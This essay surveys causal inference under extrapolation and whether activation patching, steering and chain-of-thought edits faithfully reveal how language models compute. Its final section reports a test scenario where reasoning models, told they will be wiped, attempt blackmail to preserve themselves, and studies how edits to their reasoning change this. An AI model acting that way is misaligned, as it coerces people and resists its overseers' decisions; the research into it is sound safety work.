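With δ = 2, a chance of 50% becomes 67% and a chance of 10% becomes 18%, but a chance of zero stays at zero. Patients who never get the drug still don't get it, so researchers don't need to know what it would do to them, and positivity is not required. Ring and Schomaker object that although this avoids bias, it moves too far from the original question, and the result can be hard to interpret. A hospital would learn what happens if its doctors become more likely to prescribe the drug, but not whether patients with kidney disease should have it.

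### Controlling extrapolation

Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, allow some extrapolation but penalize it. Many statistical estimates are weighted sums of observed outcomes. Suppose a researcher observes an outcome Y₀ at x = 0 and Y₁ at x = 1, then extends a straight line through them to x = 3. The estimate there is 3Y₁ − 2Y₀. The negative weight on Y₀ shows that the estimate relies on the relationship staying linear beyond x = 1. Some methods forbid negative weights, while ordinary regression places no limit on them.

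For a target case x*, the researchers choose the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Σ wᵢXᵢ − x*‖² + λ Σ wᵢ² + γ Σ max(0, −wᵢ) · ‖Xᵢ‖

The first term is small when the weighted cases resemble the target. The constant λ sets the penalty for large weights, which make the estimate noisy, and γ sets the penalty for negative ones. The method extrapolates freely when γ is zero and not at all when γ is very large. This version of the method is for outcomes with bounded slopes, as in King and Zeng's proof.

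In simulations where the true relationship was linear, the penalty on negative weights only increased the error. Where the relationship was curved, a little extrapolation helped, but a lot did harm. Researchers seldom know which case applies, so Arbour and colleagues recommend trying many values of γ and reporting how the answer changes.

They did this with a trial of 1,271 people that compared two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. The researchers wanted to estimate the difference in relapse for Hispanic women with a history of using amphetamines and benzodiazepines, but the trial included too few of them. With no penalty on extrapolation, the estimate matched linear regression. As the penalty grew, the estimate moved towards zero and in some settings changed sign. The estimated direction of the effect for these women could therefore depend on how much the analyst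 trusted linear extrapolation. The researchers recommend caution and better trial data.

### The range over which a cause works

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal claim can be true even if it fails under interventions far from the data. On his account, a relationship is causal and can explain things if it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The changes under which it holds make up its *domain of invariance*.

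Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a car's speed depends reliably on how far the driver presses the accelerator. Hills, headwinds and different fuel disrupt this relationship, and so does stamping on the pedal hard enough to break it. Woodward still thinks that the pedal's position explains the car's speed where the relationship holds, though only shallowly. Engineering principles that hold across more conditions explain it more deeply. Similarly, the van der Waals equation gives a deeper account of gases than the ideal gas law, because it also holds in some conditions where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter.

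If a driver presses the accelerator so hard that it breaks and the car does not speed up, this is poor evidence that accelerators don't control speed. The same reasoning supports the view that some failed checks reflect only unnatural inputs. But it can excuse any failure unless we can say where the relationship should stop holding without relying on the failure itself. With the car, we can see that the accelerator is broken. Woodward's account also requires a causal relationship to hold under at least one intervention.

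### Whether an intervention has to be possible

In this theory, an intervention has to be *surgical*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y:

- It takes complete control of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
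- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. If an experimenter sets the barometer's needle at random, the readings no longer predict storms, which shows that they don't cause them.

Some interventions may be physically impossible to carry out this cleanly. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon might also pull on the oceans directly. Woodward accepts the causal claim anyway, because we can use Newton's theory to reliably predict how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed. He doesn't require an intervention to be physically possible, as long as it is coherent and we can predict its result from a well-supported theory.

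Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that interventions this hypothetical add nothing to the meaning of a causal claim. We could just ask how Y would differ if X were different, as older counterfactual theories of causation did. If such interventions do add something, he argues, they lead to wrong judgements about what would have happened.

In *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woodward replies that the two approaches sometimes disagree about what is a cause. One of his examples is general relativity, whose equations relate matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime. Describing the matter and energy already requires the geometry, so no surgical intervention can change one without the other. Woodward thinks it arguable that the relationship is therefore not causal, even though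 a physicist can set the matter and energy to new values and calculate the geometry, which makes it look causal. He accepts that the example counts in his favour only for people who share that judgement.

Marcellesi's *Interventionism*, a conference abstract, argues that Woodward's earlier definition of a cause, taken literally, is too easy to satisfy because so much is logically possible. Birth control pills do not cause epilepsy, but it would be no contradiction if they did. So there is a logically possible world in which giving people the pills changes whether they have epilepsy, and that is enough for the definition to count the pills as a cause of epilepsy. Restricting the definition to worlds like ours might solve this, but Marcellesi argues that it would bring in laws of nature, which the theory was supposed to do without.

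I think the example shows that we learn very little from the mere fact that an intervention is possible. We need a trustworthy account of what would follow it. Physics provides one for the moon, but nobody has one for the hospital's patients with kidney disease.

### Interventions with a fat hand

Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes more than its target, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. Giving patients a pill may raise their hopes, which may help them recover even if the drug does nothing. A researcher can account for this by giving the control group a dummy pill, but some variables are much harder to separate.

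*Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend, 2021) gives the example of a speed gun pointed at an approaching car. The reading depends on the car's velocity, not its position. To confirm this under Woodward's definition, we would have to change the velocity while holding the position fixed. But position is the starting point plus the velocity added up over time, so changing the velocity changes the position too. We could start the faster car further back so that it passes the same spot at the moment of the reading, but then the interventions on velocity and starting point would depend on each other, which the standard definition forbids.

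Friend proposes allowing interventions that affect more than their targets, provided that other interventions compensate for the side effects. This seems sensible, and he argues that it fits scientific practice, but it works only if the researcher knows what the side effects are.

Editing a written reasoning step is also fat-handed. In the apple puzzle, changing the 3 to a 7 makes the step contradict the question, and that alone could lead the model to stop using the step. The tester can remove the contradiction by changing the question to 7 as well, but if the model then answers 12, the tester can't tell whether it used the 7 in the step or the 7 in the question. Replacing an activation can have side effects too, since the new vector may carry other information and influence the output along several paths.

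### The altered run can be observed

A political scientist can't rerun 1996 with Canada as an autocracy, but a tester who alters a neural network's input or activations can run the network and observe the result. If the question is how this network behaves in the altered state, the tester can collect data at exactly that point and average over as many runs as necessary. This is King and Zeng's easy case, in which the answer doesn't depend on a statistical model. Positivity isn't a problem either, because the tester can create the missing cases.

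The tester extrapolates only when using the result to explain ordinary runs. Suppose a network's outputs between 0 and 1 are too noisy to show whether it returns x or x². The tester enters 10 and gets 100. This refutes the claim that the network returns x for every input, but it does not show that the network returns x² between 0 and 1, because a network that returns x up to 1 and x² above 1 would also give 100. In the apple puzzle, the tester observes that the model answers 8 after the edit. The claim that the model's answer did not depend on its own written step when nobody had edited it is an extrapolation.

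How far the tester has to extrapolate depends on what was altered. If a language model miscopied the 3 as a 7 once in a million runs and produced the same text as the tester's edit, it would continue with exactly the same probabilities in both cases. Editing text is therefore like a stochastic violation of positivity, because the edited text could occur in a rare natural run. Steering an activation to a value that no prompt can produce is like a deterministic violation, a kind that Ring and Schomaker consider extremely rare in real data.

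Some of the statistical remedies have counterparts here. An on-policy edit resembles a modified treatment policy, since the tester chooses among continuations that the model writes. It has a similar limitation, because the tester learns only how the answer varies with steps the model would plausibly write, and these may not include the wrong 7.

The distance tests are less useful for networks. An average of natural values always lies inside their convex hull, so mean ablation always passes the hull test, even if the network never produces anything like that average. Natural activations lie on a curved manifold, and the hull also includes the space that the manifold curves around. King and Zeng's bound is also of little help, because its slope caps can be enormous for a network, as adversarial examples show. A small edit may therefore still change the network's processing, although a large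 one gives more reason for doubt.

Even an intervention with no side effects can fail to show how a system produces its output. For example, suppose a program returns x₂ when its two inputs agree and x₁ when they differ. Changing x₂ never changes the output, so by Woodward's standard x₂ is not a cause of it, although the program uses x₂ on every ordinary run. A programmer could discover this use by pausing the program after it compares the inputs and changing the value it is about to return. To learn whether a language model uses its written steps on ordinary runs, a tester must also look inside the network and compare how it processes the edited steps with how it processes the steps it wrote itself.

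## Whether a network uses the same mechanism when its activations are altered

Researchers usually study how a network processes a text by altering its activations and observing how the output changes. Like edited text, the altered activations may be unnatural and switch on a hidden pathway that ordinary runs never use. Grant and colleagues examined how often common methods produce unnatural activations and when this undermines the conclusion.

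### How swapped values leave the natural region

Suppose that a layer has only two activation values, and that the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r. Take two activations on the edge of the disc, one directly to the right of the centre and one directly above it. Measured from the centre, they are:

source = (r, 0)

target = (0, r)

If the tester copies the first value of the source into the target, the result is:

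patched = (r, r), at a distance of √(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r from the centre

Both values occur naturally, but the pair lies well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that a box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex shape where this cannot happen, because in such a box any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. With any other convex shape, a tester who tries enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside it.

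They found the same thing in language models. They measured three methods on Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Method | What the tester does to an activation |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Adds the average difference between activations on two kinds of input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces it with a reconstruction from a small number of learned features |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains a search to find the part that carries some variable, then swaps that part with its value from another run |

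For each of the three methods, Grant and colleagues calculated the *earth mover's distance*, the least distance that the points in one cloud must travel on average to match another cloud. They measured the distance from natural activations to the altered ones and, as a baseline, to the natural activations that the altered ones were meant to imitate. The altered activations were further away than the baseline for every method, even though such interventions often change behaviour as intended. This shows only that the network was in an unusual state, and Grant and colleagues stress that it does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

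### A decision that flips through a silent unit

A small network was built to show how an unusual state can mislead. It takes four activation values, h₁ to h₄, and feeds them to three units. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. A tester who wants to turn B into A adds the difference between the class averages:

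(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

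Both patches pass the check, so a tester who looked only at the output would conclude that the added vector carries whatever makes an input an A. In the first case, the flip goes entirely through u₃, a hidden pathway that is inactive on all four natural activations. In the second, it goes through u₁, which natural A inputs also use.

Grant and colleagues propose moving the patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural A activations. In the first case, this switches off u₃ and returns the score to zero, which they take to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural region. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify that average as an A. The same projection also undoes the flip in the second case, where u₃ played no part. So projecting into the hull can cancel an effect whether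 or not a hidden pathway caused it. Recording which units switch on, which they also suggest, is more informative here.

### Harmless changes and dormant ones

Many departures from the natural distribution do no harm. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂. A patch that adds 5 to h₁ and subtracts 5 from h₂ may produce a pair of values that never occurs, but the layer's output stays the same. In general, if W is the matrix of weights that reads the activation h, and v is a change that W maps to zero, then:

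W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Such changes lie in W's *null space*. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any change that leaves the rest of the network's behaviour the same. For example, if later layers use only the sign of some value, a patch that sets it to 0.2 has the same effect as one that sets it to 3.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. The patch that adds and subtracts 5 is harmless to a claim about what the layer outputs, but it badly distorts a claim about how much h₁ alone contributes. Sometimes the tester needs an unnatural value, because testers show that a network ignores a direction by pushing activations along it and seeing that nothing changes. Grant and colleagues call a departure *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway or has effects that the tester's experiment doesn't reveal.

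They call such unrevealed effects *dormant*. Their example extends the small network with a third class and a context value c, which stands for the rest of the input:

score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u₃ + c − 1

The network picks the class with the highest score, or the class listed first if there is a tie. After the first patch above, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore answers A, as the tester hoped, when c is at most 0.75, and C when c is higher. On the natural activations, u₃ is zero and the network cannot answer C unless c exceeds 1.25. A tester who tried only values of c up to 0.75 would report success and miss this side effect. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the activations moved outside the null space.

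### Training patches to stay close

DAS searches for a part of the activation that changes the output as predicted, and nothing in that search keeps the patched activation natural. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for straying. Suppose that a patch should produce an activation with the value u for one variable and w for another. The tester collects natural activations from inputs that really have both values, averages them to get h*, and penalises the patched activation ĥ for its distance from that average:

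penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The penalty's first term is small when the two vectors are close, and its second is lower when they point in the same direction. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance along them from 0.032 to 0.007. This version also helped when the directions were found on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

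That is fairly good evidence that closeness matters in practice, although the relation comes from artificial data. The method also requires the tester to know which variables the network represents and to have natural examples of every combination. It treats harmless and pernicious departures alike, and a smaller departure may still activate a hidden pathway. The target can also be a problem because it is an average, and in the small network above, the average of two A activations was not an A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which departures harm a given claim.

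### Noise and word replacement

Concern about unnatural activations is older than this work. In early patching experiments, researchers often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key words, then restored one component's clean activation to measure how much this helped the model recover the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with substituting similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower".

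Noise and word replacement gave very different results in a search for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts about landmarks and other subjects. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while word replacement produced hardly any peak there. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

They found a likely reason in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, which can complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this task, called *indirect object identification*, to particular *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Three of these heads, the *name movers*, attend to an earlier name and copy it. On clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to the right name. Replacing words preserved this pattern but directed it at the other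 name. Adding noise split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. With word replacement, this fully recovered the model's preference for the right name, but with noise it recovered only about half. So the noise had both removed information about the names and disrupted the mechanism that uses it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss every result obtained with noise, but they recommend word replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

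Word replacement ensures that the two starting runs are natural. It does not ensure that a mixture of them is, as the disc shows.

### The subspace illusion

Mixtures cause particular trouble when testers patch along a direction in the activation space instead of replacing a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that just copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

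h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The signal goes through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is connected but is zero on natural inputs. The tester patches along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value from another run and leaves the difference between the two units unchanged. If x is 1 here and 5 in the other run, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have the same effect on the output, although neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output on natural inputs. The patch works by transferring information about the input from h₁ to h₂, which can affect the output when it isn't zero.

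Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer, a component that processes each position separately. Earlier work had assigned this layer no significant role in the task. They then searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds its output. For each direction, they measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

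| What the tester patches | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the direction works about as well without its disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the name order. In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that a successful patch there needs hardly any learned structure.

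### Illusion or fact about networks

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, disagree with the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that such results are just facts about how networks represent information. The natural variation in a layer need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so even a good representation will usually have a disconnected part.

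They illustrate this with h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. By the proposed test, h₃ would therefore be an illusion too.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. Rescaling to this length closes the gap, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to widen it. After rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test, because only one direction in this network affects its single output. The copying network is therefore too simple for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, but the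 test did separate them in GPT-2, whose layers are much larger.

The reply is stronger on the measurements. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the preference but made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small share is still significant, because several components usually contribute to the same signal and three such shifts together would change the answer. They also reported similar illusions for recalled facts. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts, so training could have produced a direction that just returns the other fact's answer.

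The two sides later cooperated. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the illusion paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Both sides can agree on what the patch does but differ on what claim it supports. A patch along the MLP direction shows that the layer could influence the choice of name, but not that it normally does. The whole-layer patch is evidence that it doesn't, because when the tester replaced the layer's activation with its real activation from the other prompt, the preference for the right name went up slightly instead of down.

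### When other components compensate

That inference can also be wrong, because a network can behave the same without a component it normally uses. If the tester ablates one component, later ones may take over its function, which researchers call *self-repair*. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others, which found that self-repair makes patches of whole components miss important ones.

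Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how the effects of heads in GPT-2 small change when other heads are knocked out. They replaced heads' outputs with the outputs from a prompt that contained three unrelated names. Doing this to one head lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after they had knocked out the name movers. Another head hurt performance by 0.36 in the intact model but helped by 0.24 without the name movers.

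Three of the heads that earlier researchers had labelled backups contributed about as much with the name movers present as without them. The label therefore covers heads that always do the job as well as heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit explain the difference, because they raise the preference when the circuit is present and lower it when the circuit is gone. Someone who tested those heads only after disabling the circuit would be wrong about what they do in an ordinary run.

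Self-repair can occur even when the replacement value is natural, so more realistic patches don't prevent it. A head that becomes active only after an ablation fits the definition of a hidden pathway, but it hides an effect instead of creating one. To show that a component is irrelevant, a tester would have to rule out compensation, for example by removing groups of components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and far too many larger groups to test them all.

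### Interaction between a component and the rest

Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace many of these problems to what patching measures. A tester can start from a clean prompt and insert a component's corrupted value, or start from a corrupted prompt and insert its clean value. The two procedures give the same result only if the component's effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the network is doing.

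Let m be the component's signal and b the information that travels around it. Suppose both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Output of the network | Loss when the tester removes m from the clean run | Gain when the tester adds m to the corrupted run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both m and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either m or b is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

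The loss is the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), which most studies report. The gain is the *pure indirect effect* (PIE), what the component achieves by itself. The difference is the *interaction* (INT). With a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, M for the component and Y for the output:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

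NIE = PIE + INT

Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the network runs on the clean prompt but the component has its corrupted value. Adding the second and third lines cancels two terms and gives the first line.

In GPT-2 small, one name mover had a PIE of 2.575, the highest of any head, and an INT of −2.281. Its NIE was therefore only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no effect by themselves but a clear one in the intact model, because they act by passing information to other heads. A tester may therefore overlook heads that others can replace when using the NIE, and heads that need partners when using the PIE.

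### Why interaction grows with distance

Interaction comes from curvature in the part of the network after the component. Suppose the output is z², where z = m + b, and that between the corrupted and clean prompts m rises from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 3. The four runs then give:

Y(a) = 5² = 25, Y(a′, M(a)) = 2² = 4, Y(a, M(a′)) = 3² = 9, Y(a′) = 0

NIE = 25 − 9 = 16, PIE = 4 − 0 = 4, INT = 12

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general bound for smooth functions:

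|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature between the four runs)

δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and in everything that bypasses it. For z², the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the bound is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which the example reaches exactly. Had m risen by 1 instead of 2, the interaction would have been 6. If the later layers simply add their inputs, curvature is zero and so is the interaction, at any distance.

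To see how much this matters, they ranked all the heads in a model by NIE and by PIE and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task and model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word from singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | One pronoun | 0.603 |
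| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Comparing two years, GPT-2 XL | A substantially different prompt | 0.10 |

Agreement generally fell as the prompts became less alike, though the gender-bias result shows that agreement isn't guaranteed even when the prompts differ by only one word. Agreement was also lower in the larger models for the last two tasks.

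Interaction and the risk of leaving the distribution are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because both tend to grow with distance, much as King and Zeng's bound on extrapolation does. If prompts with m = 1 and b = 0 are common, a tester can find a large interaction in the table of m and b without creating an unnatural state. Conversely, the copying network is linear, so NIE and PIE agree perfectly and the interaction is zero, yet the patch produces the state (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Measuring interaction would therefore not have exposed the illusion in that network.

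Choosing very similar prompts reduces both problems but can hide what the tester is looking for. In the experiment with three unrelated names, a head that helps detect repetition ranked second by NIE. When the names only changed places, both prompts contained a repeated name, and this head dropped out of the top 26.

### Measuring how far a patch moves

A tester can compare the length of a change, ‖ĥ − h‖, with the typical distance between natural activations. To compare direction as well, many testers also calculate the cosine of the angle between the change and a natural one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The tester needs both measurements because the cosine doesn't depend on length, so a change a hundred times too long can still have a cosine of 1.

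*Mahalanobis distance* combines them by taking account of how natural activations vary:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ records how much the coordinates vary and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose two coordinates have means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because the two coordinates usually rise together.

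This measure would catch many mismatched combinations, but it assumes that the natural activations form something like an ellipse, so, like the convex hull test, it can miss a gap in the middle. Estimating Σ also takes a great many samples when a layer has thousands of dimensions. And we can't tell from distance alone whether the network responds to the change, since a patch can move activations a long way within a null space.

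Comparing the size of a patch with the distance between natural pairs can miss patches that leave the distribution. In the disc example, the patched point (r, r) lies outside the disc, but it is only r from both the source and the target, which are 1.41r apart. The patch therefore counts as smaller than ordinary variation. Whenever a tester copies some coordinates from one activation into another, the result is no further from either activation than they are from each other, by Pythagoras' theorem. This makes the comparison more useful for steering, where the tester chooses the size of the change.

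Testers can also add random vectors of the same length. If these change the answer as much as the chosen vector does, length alone may explain the effect. A random vector is a fairly weak control, however, because it may mostly change parts of the activations that have little effect on the output. A vector of the same length that carries some other meaning is a stronger control.

### A study within natural variation

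Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models work out their confidence only when asked for it or already while answering. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 a trivia question and its own answer, and asked it to rate its confidence. They intervened at the line break directly after the answer, before the model had read the request for a rating.

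In one experiment, researchers replaced the activation at the line break in one trial with the activation from another trial. Inserting a low-confidence activation into a high-confidence trial lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence controlled for the disturbance caused by the swap itself. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the point where the model gives its rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order fits the hypothesis that the model stores an evaluation of its answer and retrieves it later.

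Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their interventions had pushed the model off distribution. The shifts in activations stayed within the natural variation between pairs of trials. They were also about as large at the next token, where the same interventions had no effect on the rating. For the reason above, the comparison with pairs of trials is weak evidence when activations are swapped. The result at the next token is better evidence, because it makes it hard to attribute the effect on the rating to a general disturbance of that size.

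Self-repair, or something similar, also appeared here. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average only partly disrupted Gemma's ratings. The same replacement had no clear effect in Magistral, a reasoning model, although swapping activations at that position still changed the rating. The researchers suggest that Magistral's long chain of thought also carried information about confidence. If they had only replaced the activation with an average, they might have concluded that the position was irrelevant.

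### Vectors many times too large

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, got a very different result with *function vectors*. To make one, a tester averages the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt with scrambled examples can make the model do the task anyway. Shih and colleagues asked whether the vector recreates the model's activation when the examples are correct.

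They measured each effect as a share of what they got by inserting the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

| Intervention | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The correct prompt's own activation, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
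| Random vector, as long as the function vector | 0.175 | No more than 0.085 |
| Other meaningful vectors of that length | 0.612 to 0.665 | No more than 0.085 |

At their usual size, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrunk to natural size, they had almost no effect. Direction mattered at least in Llama, because no other vector of the same length worked nearly as well. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors, including one made for a different task, worked slightly better than the function vector, which a comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed.

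This is good evidence that the function vectors did not work by restoring the natural activation at that layer. The natural activation could still matter, since the information may be spread over several positions and layers, so that changing one of them is not enough. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so the figures don't describe steering in general. Changes this large also raise the question of whether a model can detect and report that someone has altered its activations.

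### Testing what the network does next

The same researchers describe an intervention that did seem to change the information the model was using. They trained language models to track a position through a sequence of moves and write it down after each move. Part of the position was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activation at the latest written position, without changing the text, and looked at what the model wrote after the next move.

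The model applied the next move to the edited position 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the testers kept the edit and changed the move, the next position changed to match. The move should not have mattered if the edit merely pushed the model towards some answer. The testers also inserted a real activation from a different sequence, in which the model had gone on to write something else. In 80% of cases the model followed the current move rather than the continuation from the other sequence.

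The edit was a mean difference, the same kind of intervention that gave misleading results in Grant and colleagues' small network. The evidence is more convincing here because the real activation worked as well as the constructed one, and later steps used the new value according to the rules of the task. The researchers had trained these models to write down every position, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chains of thought work this way.

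Testers could still apply the method to them. In the apple puzzle, they would leave the written 8 as it is, change its internal value to 12, and vary the next step. The model should write 13 if the next step adds one apple and 10 if it takes two away. A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "12" would not produce both answers.

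## Whether reasoning tests still fail when the edits are natural

Editing a written reasoning step always leaves the network in a state that some input could produce, but it may insert text that the model would hardly ever have written at that point. If such unfamiliar text is why checks of written reasoning fail, they should fail less often when the model writes the replacement itself. Testers can also leave the reasoning unedited and see whether a model contradicts itself on ordinary questions.

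### Letting the model write the edit

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits in a scenario that leads some reasoning models to attempt blackmail. The model plays an AI assistant that handles a company's email. It reads that the new technology chief will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. The researchers took chains of thought that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences that might deter it, such as a doubt, an ethical concern or another option. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario, where the model reports someone's misconduct.

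The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, from other models' reasoning, or from a different run of the same model. The on-policy ones came from the model's own continuations at the chosen point.

The handwritten, off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. A tester who used only the handwritten sentences would have concluded that the decision hardly depended on the written reasoning.

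The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion:

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged only: blackmail | Acknowledged only: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
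| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |

Sentences that the same model had written in a different run did no better than handwritten ones. Whether a sentence fits its context therefore seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it.

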